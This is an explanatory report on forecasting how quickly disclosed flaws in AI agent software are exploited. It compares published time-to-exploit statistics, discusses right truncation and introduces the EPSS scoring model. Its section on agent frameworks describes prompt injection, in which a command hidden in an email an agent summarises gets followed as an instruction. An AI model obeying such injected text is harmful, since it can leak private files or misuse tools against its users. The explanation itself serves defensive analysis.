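# Forecasting how fast disclosed AI agent vulnerabilities get exploited in the wild

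## Disclosure, exploitation and the software at issue

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets someone do what the software's owner did not permit, such as reading another customer's files or running a program on a server without an account. Researchers and vendors publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year. As far as anyone can tell, attackers never use most of them, but they use some within hours of the announcement and others only years later. Forecasting exploitation means estimating, around the day a vulnerability becomes public, whether attackers will use it against real systems and how soon. Administrators want that estimate because they cannot fix everything at once. Software maintainers want it because when they publish, and in how much detail, may affect whether and how soon attackers exploit the vulnerability.

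For over two decades, security researchers have studied how fast disclosed vulnerabilities in ordinary software get exploited. Software for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, is much newer. The frameworks, gateways and notebooks around agents have their own flaws and only a short history of attacks, so it is an open question how far the older statistics apply to them.

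### The life of one flaw

A hypothetical open-source agent builder has a web endpoint that runs code on the server for anyone who sends a request, because its programmers forgot to require a login.

A researcher finds the flaw on 2 March and tells the maintainers privately on 4 March, which begins a process called coordinated disclosure. *CVD in a Nutshell*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the usual steps. The maintainers check the report, prepare a remedy, and announce the flaw and the remedy together. Users then install the remedy. The period before the announcement, when everyone involved keeps the flaw secret, is called an embargo.

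On 20 March the maintainers put their fix into the project's public code repository, and on 27 March they release a new version that contains it. The advisory, which describes the flaw and names the fixed version, follows on 1 April. In open-source projects, this means the fix is visible before the warning, and a skilled reader can sometimes work out the flaw from the fix. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 832 flaws in Java libraries and found that maintainers had fixed 43% of them with no public hint that the change concerned security. For most of the others, something public, such as a bug report or a proposed code change, mentioned the flaw before the fix went in.

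The flaw also gets a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) state that the organisation that assigned the number should publish the entry within 24 hours of disclosing the number and must do so within 72. Here the entry appears on 3 April. An administrator who watches only the catalogue learns of the flaw two days late, which matters a good deal if attackers need less time than that to exploit it.

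On 2 April someone posts exploit code, which takes advantage of the flaw, and that evening somebody starts scanning the internet for servers running the program. On 4 April an attacker tries to run code on a honeypot, a decoy system that a security firm uses to record attacks. On 9 April an attacker breaks into a real company's server and copies its passwords. On 5 May CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

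So how long did attackers take? It depends on which two dates one subtracts.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, 2 March | Attempt on the honeypot, 4 April | 33 |
| Fix visible in the repository, 20 March | Attempt on the honeypot, 4 April | 15 |
| Advisory, 1 April | Attempt on the honeypot, 4 April | 3 |
| CVE entry, 3 April | Attempt on the honeypot, 4 April | 1 |
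| Advisory, 1 April | Break-in at the company, 9 April | 8 |
| Advisory, 1 April | KEV listing, 5 May | 34 |

Each row could reasonably be called a "time to exploit". Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, define ten intervals over a flaw's life. Their "time to exploit" starts at the earliest known date of discovery, report or disclosure, and they call the more familiar interval, from disclosure to first observed exploitation, "disclosure to exploit". Studies also date disclosure differently. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy use the date of the earliest public document that describes the flaw, while Hasan and colleagues use the day an entry appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's annotated copy of the CVE catalogue.

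Real flaws rarely have a timeline this complete. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, collected 3,758 flaws with some evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98% of them and a fix for 15.7%, but could not date the private report to the vendor for any. The exploitation dates are the least reliable, because 2,401 of them are the day a catalogue listed the flaw and only 875 are first sightings by a honeypot or similar sensor. CISA opened its catalogue on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries, so a dataset that treats listing dates as exploitation dates will wrongly show all 287 as first exploited that day.

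The order of events varies, as does the time between them. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* treats a case as six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users deploy it, the public learns of the flaw, exploit code becomes public, and attacks occur. Six events can fall in at most 720 orders, some of them impossible, such as deploying a fix before it is ready. In a zero-day attack, exploitation comes before the advisory or the fix. Hasan and colleagues had full dates for 593 flaws, and for 106 of them the NVD entry came out before any fixed release, leaving users with a publicly known flaw and no fix for between a few days and more than four months. Beardsley, who once ran the KEV section at CISA, reports in a February 2026 paper for the security firm runZero that public exploit tools usually predate the KEV listing, sometimes by years. He also found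 two flaws that CISA had added to the KEV list at least nine months before their CVE entries were published. For a Fortinet flaw in November 2025, the CVE entry, the KEV listing and a public exploit all appeared on the same day.

Deployment, the last event, continues well after the others. Hasan and colleagues observed 1,677 cases of a project adopting a fixed library, and 85% of them came after the flaw was listed in the NVD. This lag makes n-day attacks, which target flaws that are already public, worth an attacker's time.

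### Probe, attempt, compromise

The sweep on 2 April, the honeypot attempt on 4 April and the break-in on 9 April are different kinds of event, but reports of "exploitation within hours" often don't distinguish between them. A probe (or scan) shows that a server exists, and perhaps which version it runs. An attempt uses the flaw but gains the attacker nothing of value, because the target has the fix or is a decoy. A compromise gives the attacker something of value.

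CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts both attempted and successful attacks as "active exploitation". It classes even a successful attack on a honeypot as an attempt, because the attacker gets no genuine information. Scanning, security research and the existence of exploit code alone do not count. A KEV listing therefore does not prove that an attack on a real target has succeeded.

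There is a good case for counting exploitation attempts, because a honeypot operator can date them to the second and they show that somebody had a working method and was willing to use it. Victims may take months to notice a break-in and may never disclose when it began. But a honeypot records only attacks on the software it imitates, only after it starts imitating that software, and mostly from attackers who try every address they can find. It will not record an attacker who quietly targets a single company.

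Mixing the categories can badly distort a dataset. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first run, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code, because one data collector gave both the same label. After the correction, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86.

Probes are also harder to distinguish from exploitation attempts for some flaws than for others, and the hard cases are common in agent software. If the defect is a missing login check, requesting the protected page without logging in both tests for the flaw and exploits it. CISA's wording refers to the execution of malicious code, which fits badly when the attacker only needs to read a stored password. CISA is less strict in practice. For example, in December 2025 it listed a MongoDB flaw that leaks memory.

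A flaw can be exploited and still be missing from CISA's catalogue. Beardsley gives four conditions for a listing: a CVE number, a reasonable way to mitigate the flaw, evidence of exploitation, and relevance to US federal interests. A Windows flaw known as BlackLotus was still missing in early 2026 because CISA could not order agencies to do anything practical about it. The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own KEV catalogue, which does not require a mitigation or federal relevance and sometimes lists flaws sooner. A flaw in an AI tool that few government offices run could plausibly be exploited for years without appearing on CISA's list.

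### Why severity is not likelihood

Most advisories include a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 labelled High and 9.0 or above Critical. The base score depends on fixed properties of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, needs an account or needs a victim to click something, and how much the attacker can then read, alter or knock offline. *Vulnerability Metrics*, the NVD's guide to the score, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". CVSS has separate threat metrics that change as events unfold, but the NVD does not fill them in.

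A base score doesn't depend on how many people run the software or whether any criminal has a use for the flaw. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues studied 75,807 flaws and found that a higher score raised the likelihood of public exploit code only slightly. Flaws known to have been exploited don't always have high scores either. Of the 1,488 flaws in the KEV catalogue in January 2026, Beardsley counts about a sixth rated Medium or Low, and only 32% that would let an attacker straight in over the network without an account or a victim's help.

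The scores are also inconsistent. When a vendor withholds details, NVD analysts assume the worst and may assign a 10. Beardsley notes that vendors tend to score their own flaws low while researchers score them high. The choice of scorer has mattered more since April, when NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the NVD, announced that it would no longer analyse every entry or routinely add its own score where the submitter had supplied one. US patching policy has also moved away from relying on severity alone. According to ExecutiveGov, the directive that CISA (2026) issued in June bases urgency on whether the system faces the public, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain.

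The severity score also does little to distinguish one agent software flaw from another. Any flaw that lets a stranger run code on a server without logging in will score in or near the Critical band, and the same programming mistake recurs across tools. A forecaster comparing a dozen such flaws learns little from the scores if they are all above 9.

### Agent frameworks and the tools around them

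A language model only produces text, and an agent framework turns that text into actions. The framework sends the model a goal and a list of available tools (search the web, query a database, send an email, run a program), and the model replies with the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. Ordinary code in the framework then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the job is done or something stops it.

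Language-model tooling is a wider group of products around the frameworks. Gateways give a company's programs a single point of access to several model providers. Model servers run models on the company's own machines. Workflow builders, such as Langflow, let people assemble an agent by connecting boxes on a screen, some of which hold code that the server will run. Notebooks, such as Marimo, are web pages for writing and running code piece by piece. Tool connectors give a model access to files, calendars or databases.

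AI agent software stores many credentials. An agent that reads email needs a mailbox token, and one that answers questions about sales needs a database password. Nearly all of these programs also store the API keys that model providers use to bill customers, and a gateway may hold the keys for a whole company. A thief can immediately resell these keys or use them at the victim's expense, without exploring the victim's network.

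They are also often reachable from the internet. Their interface is a web page, and developers run them on rented cloud machines to get graphics processors, then open them up so that colleagues can log in from elsewhere or a chat service can send them messages. Many began as tools for one person on one laptop, where a login seemed pointless, and their default settings still reflect that. Under the CVE rules, the organisations that assign numbers should treat a default setting that allows direct exploitation as a vulnerability, but they may decline if the default is well documented and widely known. A documented but insecure default can therefore end up without a CVE number, which keeps it out of CISA's catalogue.

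Much of this software is designed to run code, so its worst conventional flaws tend to be missing checks on who is making a request. If a login check is missing, anyone who can reach the server may be able to use functions meant for its owner. A code execution flaw lets an attacker run any program they choose on the server. Both are defects in ordinary code that a new version can fix. An attack that works once will usually work on every unpatched copy, which makes it well suited to automation.

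Prompt injection, by contrast, uses text that a model follows even though its author had no authority to give it instructions, such as a command buried in an email that an agent has to summarise. The model receives its owner's instructions and the outsider's text in one stream, with no reliable way to separate them. The attacker does not need access to the server, only for the agent to read something they wrote. The same attack may work on one try and fail on the next. Vendors can make it harder or limit what the agent can do when an attack succeeds, but they cannot fix the problem by correcting a single line of code. An injected instruction may also lead the agent to use a tool with an ordinary software flaw, so the effects can still be those of a conventional attack.

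Under the CVE rules, organisations that assign CVE numbers may not reject a case solely because it involves artificial intelligence. The rules also advise against treating a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. On a plain reading, bypassing a filter for injected text would usually not get a CVE number, but a product that lets injected text send out private files might well get one. Counts of prompt-injection CVEs depend on how each organisation makes this distinction. Honeypots built to catch hostile web requests will mostly miss prompt-injection attacks.

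### The two quantities to forecast

A forecast for a newly disclosed flaw has two parts. Call *p* the probability that attackers ever exploit it. Call *F(t)* the probability that they have started within *t* days of disclosure, given that they exploit it at some point. The chance of exploitation within *t* days is then

*P(t) = p × F(t)*

Most of the alarming figures in circulation describe only *F*. Data from Householder and colleagues show how much that omits, although they cover the publication of exploit code, not attacks. Over six years, 3,164 of their 75,807 flaws acquired a public exploit, so *p* is about 4%. The median wait among those flaws was two days. This means that about one in fifty of all the flaws had a public exploit by the second day, not half, as the median alone might suggest.

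Estimating *p* requires data on the flaws that nobody attacked, which incident reports leave out. Estimating *F* requires attacked flaws with reasonably accurate dates, and enough elapsed time for the slow cases to appear. Whether a flaw will "ever" be exploited is a question with no end date, so forecasters set a window instead. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), for example, uses 30 days.

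Forecasters see only reports of exploitation, so a flaw that attackers use without being caught is counted as unexploited. If a fraction *p* of flaws is exploited and a fraction *d* of those produces a public report, the measured rate is *p × d*. The fraction *d* may be fairly high for a missing login check on a popular tool that honeypots imitate, but it is probably close to zero for a prompt injection that made an agent forward one confidential file.

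## Published time-to-exploit figures and why they disagree

Published statistics on exploitation speed usually reduce *F(t)* to a mean or median number of days. For 2025, that number is 120 days, five days, zero days or minus seven days, depending on the source. The figures differ because the sources selected different vulnerabilities, measured the time between different events, and averaged in different ways.

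### Early measurements

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy trace research on these intervals back to 2000, when Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh proposed a life-cycle model of vulnerabilities and tried it on three case studies. In 2012 Bilge and Dumitraş searched telemetry from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for periods of 19 days to 30 months and an average of 312 days. Attack volume rose by up to five orders of magnitude once those flaws became public. Long zero-day campaigns and surges of attacks after disclosure therefore both predate the current alarm about how fast flaws are exploited.

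*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites two further studies on how disclosing or patching a flaw affects attacks. Arora and colleagues found in 2006 that attacks become more frequent in the short run, and Mitra and Ransbotham found in 2015 that they come earlier in the flaw's life. In an older report, *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v7*, the research firm Cyentia found that exploitation came 98 days earlier on average when exploit code was released before the patch.

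In Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues' *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (2020), the median wait for public exploit code is two days, but the mean is 91 days because a minority of exploits took very long to appear. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measured nominally the same interval in 2026 and got a median of 610 days, about 300 times as long. They started from flaws with some evidence of exploitation, counted only cases where the code came after disclosure, and took their dates from one public archive and from posts in chat channels, so they missed code that had been posted earlier elsewhere.

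### The series in circulation

Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, publishes a mean time-to-exploit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative. AlgeriaTech News reports minus one day for 2024 and minus seven for 2025. A negative mean indicates that, on average, the first attack came before the patch.

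According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, Mandiant's Charrier and Weiner tracked a small sample of 138 exploited flaws for 2023, 97 of them zero-days, and reported a mean time-to-exploit of five days. Charrier and Weiner called the figure conservative, because victims and vendors rarely publish the date of first exploitation, or give only the month or quarter. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, quotes Google's figures for n-days: attackers used 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Those shares match 5, 12 and 23 of the 41 n-days in the 2023 sample, so each percentage probably represents at most 23 flaws.

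A mean over zero-days and n-days together also combines negative and positive numbers, so it can fall even if attackers get no faster. In an invented sample of 100 flaws, attackers exploit the zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and the n-days an average of 12 days after it. With 40 zero-days and 60 n-days, the mean is about minus one day. With 60 zero-days and 40 n-days, it is about minus seven, though administrators still have an average of 12 days to patch an n-day. These means match Mandiant's figures for 2024 and 2025, but it is unclear whether Mandiant's sample changed in this way. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's annual report, mentions the falling mean in a passage on zero-days and on espionage groups that target VPNs and routers, and a sample with many such cases would behave like the one in the example.

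The sharpest drop appears in Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that Tom's Hardware says was created by Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig. The dashboard takes CVEs that appear on a list of exploited flaws, groups them by the year in the CVE number, and computes each group's median time to exploit. In the table that accompanies Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, the median falls from 771 days for 2018 to 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023, half a day for 2024, and zero for 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware also reported the dashboard's forecast that the interval would shrink to an hour in 2027 and eventually to a minute.

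VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a far longer median, at 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck includes every flaw it added to its KEV catalogue in the period, whatever the flaw's age. The code in its *Exploitation Timelines* subtracts the NVD publication date from the date of listing and groups the results by year of listing. A flaw published in 2019 and listed in 2026 therefore adds a wait of about seven years to the 2026 figures.

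Two more medians, both based on CISA's catalogue, differ almost fiftyfold. *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security firm Rapid7, gives a median of 5.0 days from publication to CISA listing for 2025, down from 8.5 in 2024. The mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, by the consultant Heaton (2026), gives a median of 242 days. Rapid7 counted only newly disclosed flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more, while Heaton counted 1,732 entries, including all the old flaws that CISA added when it opened the catalogue in 2021 and afterwards. In Heaton's count, 45% of the flaws were listed more than a year after publication, and a quarter took longer than 1,348 days.

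| Source | Flaws in the sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Exploited flaws its analysts track, with zero-days | Patch | First exploitation they can date | Mean 63 days (2018), −1 (2024), −7 (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Exploited CVEs, by year in the CVE number | NVD publication | First evidence, mostly from a KEV catalogue | Median 771 days (2018), 0 (2025 and 2026) |
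| VulnCheck | All flaws it listed in the period | CVE publication | Evidence or listing date in its own catalogue | Median 120 days (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | New flaws with CVSS 7 to 10 | CVE publication | CISA listing | Median 8.5 days (2024), 5.0 (2025) |
| Heaton | 1,732 flaws in CISA's catalogue | CVE publication | CISA listing | Median 242 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 2,389 flaws with exploitation evidence after disclosure | Earliest public document | Earliest evidence, bulk listings left out | Median 298 days |

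Some press figures measure from a later point still, the publication of exploit code. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public exploit code within 48 hours, and in the fastest case 35 minutes after the code appeared. The 91% presumably covers only flaws that CrowdStrike had already seen under attack. It can hardly cover all flaws with public exploit code, because public archives hold tens of thousands of exploits, while the KEV catalogues confirm exploitation for a few thousand flaws. For flaws already under attack, 91% is a believable figure for how fast attackers pick up published code.

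AlgeriaTech News makes the same mistake more plainly when it writes that attackers exploit 28.3% of all disclosed CVEs within 24 hours. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 new CVEs in the first eight months of 2026, so 28.3% would be more than 16,000 flaws. The KEV catalogues that Zero Day Clock follows added only 674 in that time, including old flaws. The article almost certainly reports *F*, a share of exploited flaws, as *P*, a share of all disclosed flaws. Its 28.3% is close to VulnCheck's *F* of 28.93% for 2025.

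### How a short observation period creates zero-days

When an analyst compares recent flaws with older ones, the recent group includes only flaws that were exploited quickly, because slower exploitation has not happened yet. For example, a flaw disclosed four months ago cannot yet have taken two years to be exploited. This bias is called right truncation, and VulnCheck's counts are good enough to show how large it can get.

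Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026, 116 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of CVE publication (two of these had no published entry). Another 75 had evidence of exploitation dating from 1 to 31 days after publication. Of the remaining 304, 156 took 32 days to a year, 56 took one to two years, 37 took two to four years, and 55 took more than four years.

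Suppose 495 flaws become public on the same day and attackers exploit them with exactly that timing. The exploits an analyst sees depend on when the analyst looks.

| Time since publication | Exploited so far | Share on or before publication day | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 191 | 61% | Zero |
| 1 year | 347 | 33% | Under a month |
| 2 years | 403 | 29% | Just over a month |
| 4 years | 440 | 26% | Between one month and a year |
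| No limit | 495 | 23% | About 80 days |

After 31 days, 116 of the 191 known cases (61%) look like zero-days, and the median time-to-exploit is zero. The same flaws would later show a median of 80 days. Anyone who compared the 31-day figure with the final figure for an older group would see a collapse in time-to-exploit, even though the attackers in this example never change their behaviour.

Zero Day Clock's 2026 group closely resembles the first row. On 11 May 2026, when the dashboard's makers ran their check, it held 44 flaws, of which 68% counted as zero-days, and the median time-to-exploit was zero. These flaws had been public for up to four months, so 61% is a slightly high benchmark. If publication dates were spread evenly from January to May, VulnCheck's timing would give a zero-day share a little above one half, or about 23 of the 44 flaws. The dashboard counted 30, so truncation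 could explain most of the 68%. The other seven could reflect chance, differences in dating or attackers moving faster.

The example shows the mechanism and its rough size, but it doesn't estimate the timing of any real group, because VulnCheck's 495 flaws come from many publication years. The 55 slowest appeared before mid-2022, when fewer CVEs came out each year, so a real 2026 group might have a longer tail. But some of the old flaws may have been under attack for years before anyone recorded it, which would make the example's tail too long.

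Gerlach anticipates this objection but is wrong to reject it. By August the dashboard's mean for 2026 had fallen to minus 23 hours, and Gerlach argues that truncation can pull a mean towards zero but never below it. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws, 20 of them 30 days before disclosure, 10 of them 10 days after it, and 70 a year after it. The full mean is plus 250 days, but an analyst who looks a month after disclosure sees only 30 flaws, with a mean of about minus 17 days. Gerlach is right that a negative mean requires some real attacks before disclosure. But the 2012 study found that such attacks were already happening, and truncation removes the late cases that used to outweigh them. Trimming the top and bottom 5% of values, as the dashboard does, doesn't help, because the slow cases are already missing.

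The solution is to observe each group of flaws for the same length of time and ignore whatever comes later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* does this for flaws published from January 2024 to March 2026, which it follows to October 2026. If *P* is the publication date, *E* the date of the first public evidence of exploitation and *h* the length of the window, a flaw counts as a zero-day when *E ≤ P* and as an n-day when *P < E ≤ P + h*. A flaw with no public evidence of exploitation by *P + h* counts as unexploited, so the measure does not cover slow exploitation.

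### The argument over Zero Day Clock

Brian Martin, who writes as Jericho, published a detailed criticism of the dashboard in March 2026, titled *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter*. Martin likes the idea of the project. The post discloses that Martin works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the free lists behind the dashboard.

Martin's first complaint is about the definition. At the time, one page of the site measured the gap from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, and another measured the gap from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit, so the two pages used four different dates. An earlier description of the method supports the complaint, because it ended the clock when an exploit-code repository was created on GitHub. The current description, in Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, is much clearer. The clock runs from NVD publication to the first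 confirmed sign of exploitation, and only flaws with a KEV listing are included. The page also gives the total Martin asked for. The 3,500 or so exploited flaws are 1.5% of the about 235,000 CVEs published since 2018.

The dashboard still uses exploit code to date flaws from before 2022, for which the catalogues have few early records. Exploit code supplies 19% of all its dates, or about 670 of the 3,515 in the May table. Only 1,413 of the flaws in that table are from 2018 to 2021. If exploit code was used only for flaws from before 2022, nearly half the dates for those four years record when somebody published exploit code.

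Most of the other early dates come from catalogues that did not exist when the flaws were published. A flaw published in 2018 that takes its date from CISA's list gets a wait of almost three years or more, even if attackers used it the week it was published. This is Martin's complaint about thin early records, the most damaging one for the trend. Almost nobody kept lists of exploited CVEs in 2018, and detection tools of the period mostly used generic signatures that did not name a CVE. The 771-day median for 2018 therefore mixes late listing dates, which lengthen the wait, with exploit-code dates, which probably shorten it, so it is a poor measure of how long attackers took. Truncation cannot explain the figure, since VulnCheck's timing never gives a median above 80 days, however long one waits. The dashboard's steep line is also missing cases at its recent end.

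Martin's third point is that a flaw's CVE entry can lag behind its disclosure. In an extreme case, a Sendmail flaw that became public in 1983 has a CVE number from 1999. If a vendor announces a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the CVE entry appears on Friday, the dashboard records a zero-day. The published method doesn't correct for this, because it still counts from the NVD date. It only drops waits below minus 180 days, which removes the extreme cases but keeps two-day ones like this.

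Martin reports that for 2024 the Zero Day Clock dashboard had 320 zero-days and VulnDB had 89. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Zero Day Clock counts exploitation on the day of publication as a zero-day. In Heaton's table, CISA listed 231 flaws on or before the day of publication, 159 of them on the day itself and 72 earlier. If the dashboard's 320 split in the same proportion, about 100 would have evidence of exploitation before publication, which is close to VulnDB's 89. That may be a coincidence, because the two catalogues work differently, but most of the disagreement could come from whether same-day exploitation counts as a zero-day.

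Errors in the underlying catalogues are harder to check from outside. Martin reports finding dozens of entries in VulnCheck's list that didn't belong there. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that another catalogue had copied the CVE's publication time, to the second, as the listing date for 375 flaws. Treating those as real listing dates raised the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 69 to 157.

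The dashboard has a published recipe that lets anyone recompute its table, and an AI agent with no prior knowledge of the project has followed it successfully. This shows that the arithmetic is right, which Martin never disputed. One of the checks was that the curve behind the forecasts fits the yearly medians closely (an R² of at least 0.98). That fit is not evidence about 2027, because late catalogues have inflated some of the medians and truncation has pushed others to zero.

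*The Signatories* acknowledges the truncation problem only at the very end, under limitations. The site had changed a great deal by early September 2026. The rebuilt version compares groups of flaws over the same 90 days of life. It labels each listing date as the date of listing and notes that exploitation may have begun earlier. Its severity chart shows that attackers exploited about 270 of every 10,000 Critical flaws within 90 days, compared with 92 of every 10,000 rated High.

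*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) repeats the calculation on 1,632 exploited flaws in the European Union's vulnerability database. It removes every older group whose wait is inflated by late listing and still finds the original trend, with the wait shrinking to days. But removing those groups does not correct the recent ones, and a recent group with a short history will show a wait of days whatever attackers do.

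### What has sped up

VulnCheck's report counts the flaws that reached its KEV catalogue within 31 days of publication. Truncation doesn't affect this count for flaws that have been public for at least a month, because they have all had the same time to qualify. On a half-year basis, the count was 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, and it was roughly 200 for the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure could rise a little, because flaws from the last weeks of June may not have had their full month. By this measure, fast exploitation has barely grown in two years, which is hard to reconcile with a median time-to-exploit that fell to zero.

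VulnCheck's own median fell from 120 days to 80 because fewer old flaws entered the list relative to new ones. Flaws more than two years old made up 26% of the listings in 2025 and 19% in the first half of 2026, a shift that would be expected when the number of new CVEs is growing quickly. The share of flaws with evidence of exploitation before publication or within 31 days barely changed, from 38% in 2025 (336 of the 884 in the firm's chart) to 39% in the first half of 2026 (191 of 495). The report interprets the lower median as faster exploitation, but this breakdown suggests otherwise.

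VulnCheck listed about 128 flaws per half-year in 2025 that were exploited on or before publication, and 116 in early 2026. The number exploited 1 to 31 days after publication rose from about 40 per half-year to 75. Earlier publication could explain some of this shift, since a CVE entry that comes out two days sooner can move a flaw from the first group to the second.

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026). The group counted 141 flaws that were both new and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds. Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers quickly turning disclosed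 flaws into working attacks, possibly with help from AI, and explicitly not to a flood of new zero-days. They cite a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which one group of attackers exploited within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven.

Google's count rises much faster than VulnCheck's 31-day count, and the published figures don't establish why. Google counts far fewer flaws, so its set is probably more selective, and a few dozen extra cases make a large percentage increase. Rapid7's count of exploited High and Critical flaws also doubled, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Its median of 5.0 days is weaker evidence, because CISA may simply have become quicker at listing flaws. Also, if Rapid7 counted both years up to the same date, slow cases from 2024 had an extra year to appear. That would raise the 2024 mean in particular, and the mean fell more than the median.

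All these totals depend on who is watching for exploitation. Content management systems, mostly WordPress plugins, made up a third of VulnCheck's listings in early 2026. The web version of *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) links the jump in exploited CVEs since 2024 to three WordPress security firms that began assigning CVE numbers to plugin flaws in bulk. One of them, Patchstack, was the first to report 70 of the 495 exploited flaws. According to Zero Day Clock's rebuilt site, listings for web publishing software rose from 6.1 a month in 2021 to 25.8 in 2026, while those for operating systems rose from 6.9 to 7.3. Attackers were surely breaking into WordPress sites in 2021 as well, so some of the increase probably reflects more reporting.

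Meanwhile, the probability that attackers exploit a given new flaw has fallen. VulnCheck divides new KEV listings by new CVEs and gets 2.7% for the second half of 2023 and 1.4% for the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2026, the number of new CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number of new listings rose 10%. Zero Day Clock's makers now refuse to compute this ratio because, they say, the CVE Program has let many more organisations assign numbers, which increases the denominator but has no effect on attackers. The numerator is also a problem because it includes flaws from earlier years.

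A cleaner estimate divides VulnCheck's 31-day counts by Zero Day Clock's totals for published CVEs. In one half of 2024, about 196 of 20,000 flaws (1%) reached VulnCheck's catalogue within a month. In the first half of 2026, about 200 of 36,000 did (a little under 0.6%). Microsoft's monthly patches show the same pattern on a small scale. The security firm Brinqa counted 167 fixes in the first of six consecutive releases in 2026 and 966 in the last, while the number of flaws already under attack at release stayed between zero and two.

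The average has fallen because the catalogue filled up with flaws that nobody attacks. The kind of flaw that attackers wanted in 2024, such as one that gives a stranger control of a popular server, is probably no less likely to be exploited because thousands of minor flaws are published alongside it. For a forecaster, 0.6% is a starting point for *P(31)*, but a rather poor one for any particular flaw, because the rate for Critical flaws is several times higher and even that group mixes popular products with obscure ones.

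## The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Unlike a flat rate such as 0.6% a month, the estimate depends on what is publicly known about each flaw, such as who makes the software, what an attacker could do with the flaw and whether exploit code is in circulation. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes the scores daily for free, as numbers between 0 and 1.

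### What counts as exploitation

EPSS's developers get their data on attacks from organisations that run sensors. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) lists Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise as the suppliers. Their sensors are intrusion-detection systems, which compare traffic with the patterns of known attacks, and honeypots. The suppliers report which CVEs they saw under attack on which days, and the developers merge the reports into one yes-or-no value per CVE per day.

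Any recorded attempt counts as exploitation, even if it failed or the target did not run the vulnerable software. A bot that tries the same ten-year-old exploit on every internet address therefore produces a "yes" on each day it runs. By this loose standard, attackers tried to exploit 12,243 flaws between July 2016 and December 2022, or 6.4% of all published flaws. Zero Day Clock's figure of 1.5%, for flaws published since 2018, is based on KEV listings, which require stronger evidence.

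EPSS counts an exploitation attempt whether or not it succeeds, but only if a sensor detects it. A sensor raises an alert only if somebody has written a pattern for that particular attack, and most sensors sit where a company's network meets the internet, so most targeted attacks go unrecorded. An EPSS score therefore estimates the rate of reported exploitation (*p × d* in the earlier notation), not the true rate. It also covers any attempt in the next 30 days, not only the first, so it corresponds to *P(30)* only on the day of disclosure. A high score for a flaw from 2017 mostly means that bots are still trying to exploit it.

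### From a spreadsheet to a thousand variables

In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) wanted the original model to be something an administrator could run in a spreadsheet. They studied 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018 and found sightings of exploitation within 12 months for 921 (3.7%). Every flaw had a full year of observation, so right truncation did not affect the result.

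They fitted a logistic regression, which adds up points for each property of a flaw and converts the total into a probability. Of its 16 variables, these matter most for the example below:

*L = −6.18 + 2.44 (Microsoft product) + 2.00 (exploit in an attack toolkit) + 1.50 (public exploit code) + 1.01 × ln(references + 1) + 0.57 (code execution) + 0.23 (remote)*

*probability = 1 / (1 + e^−L)*

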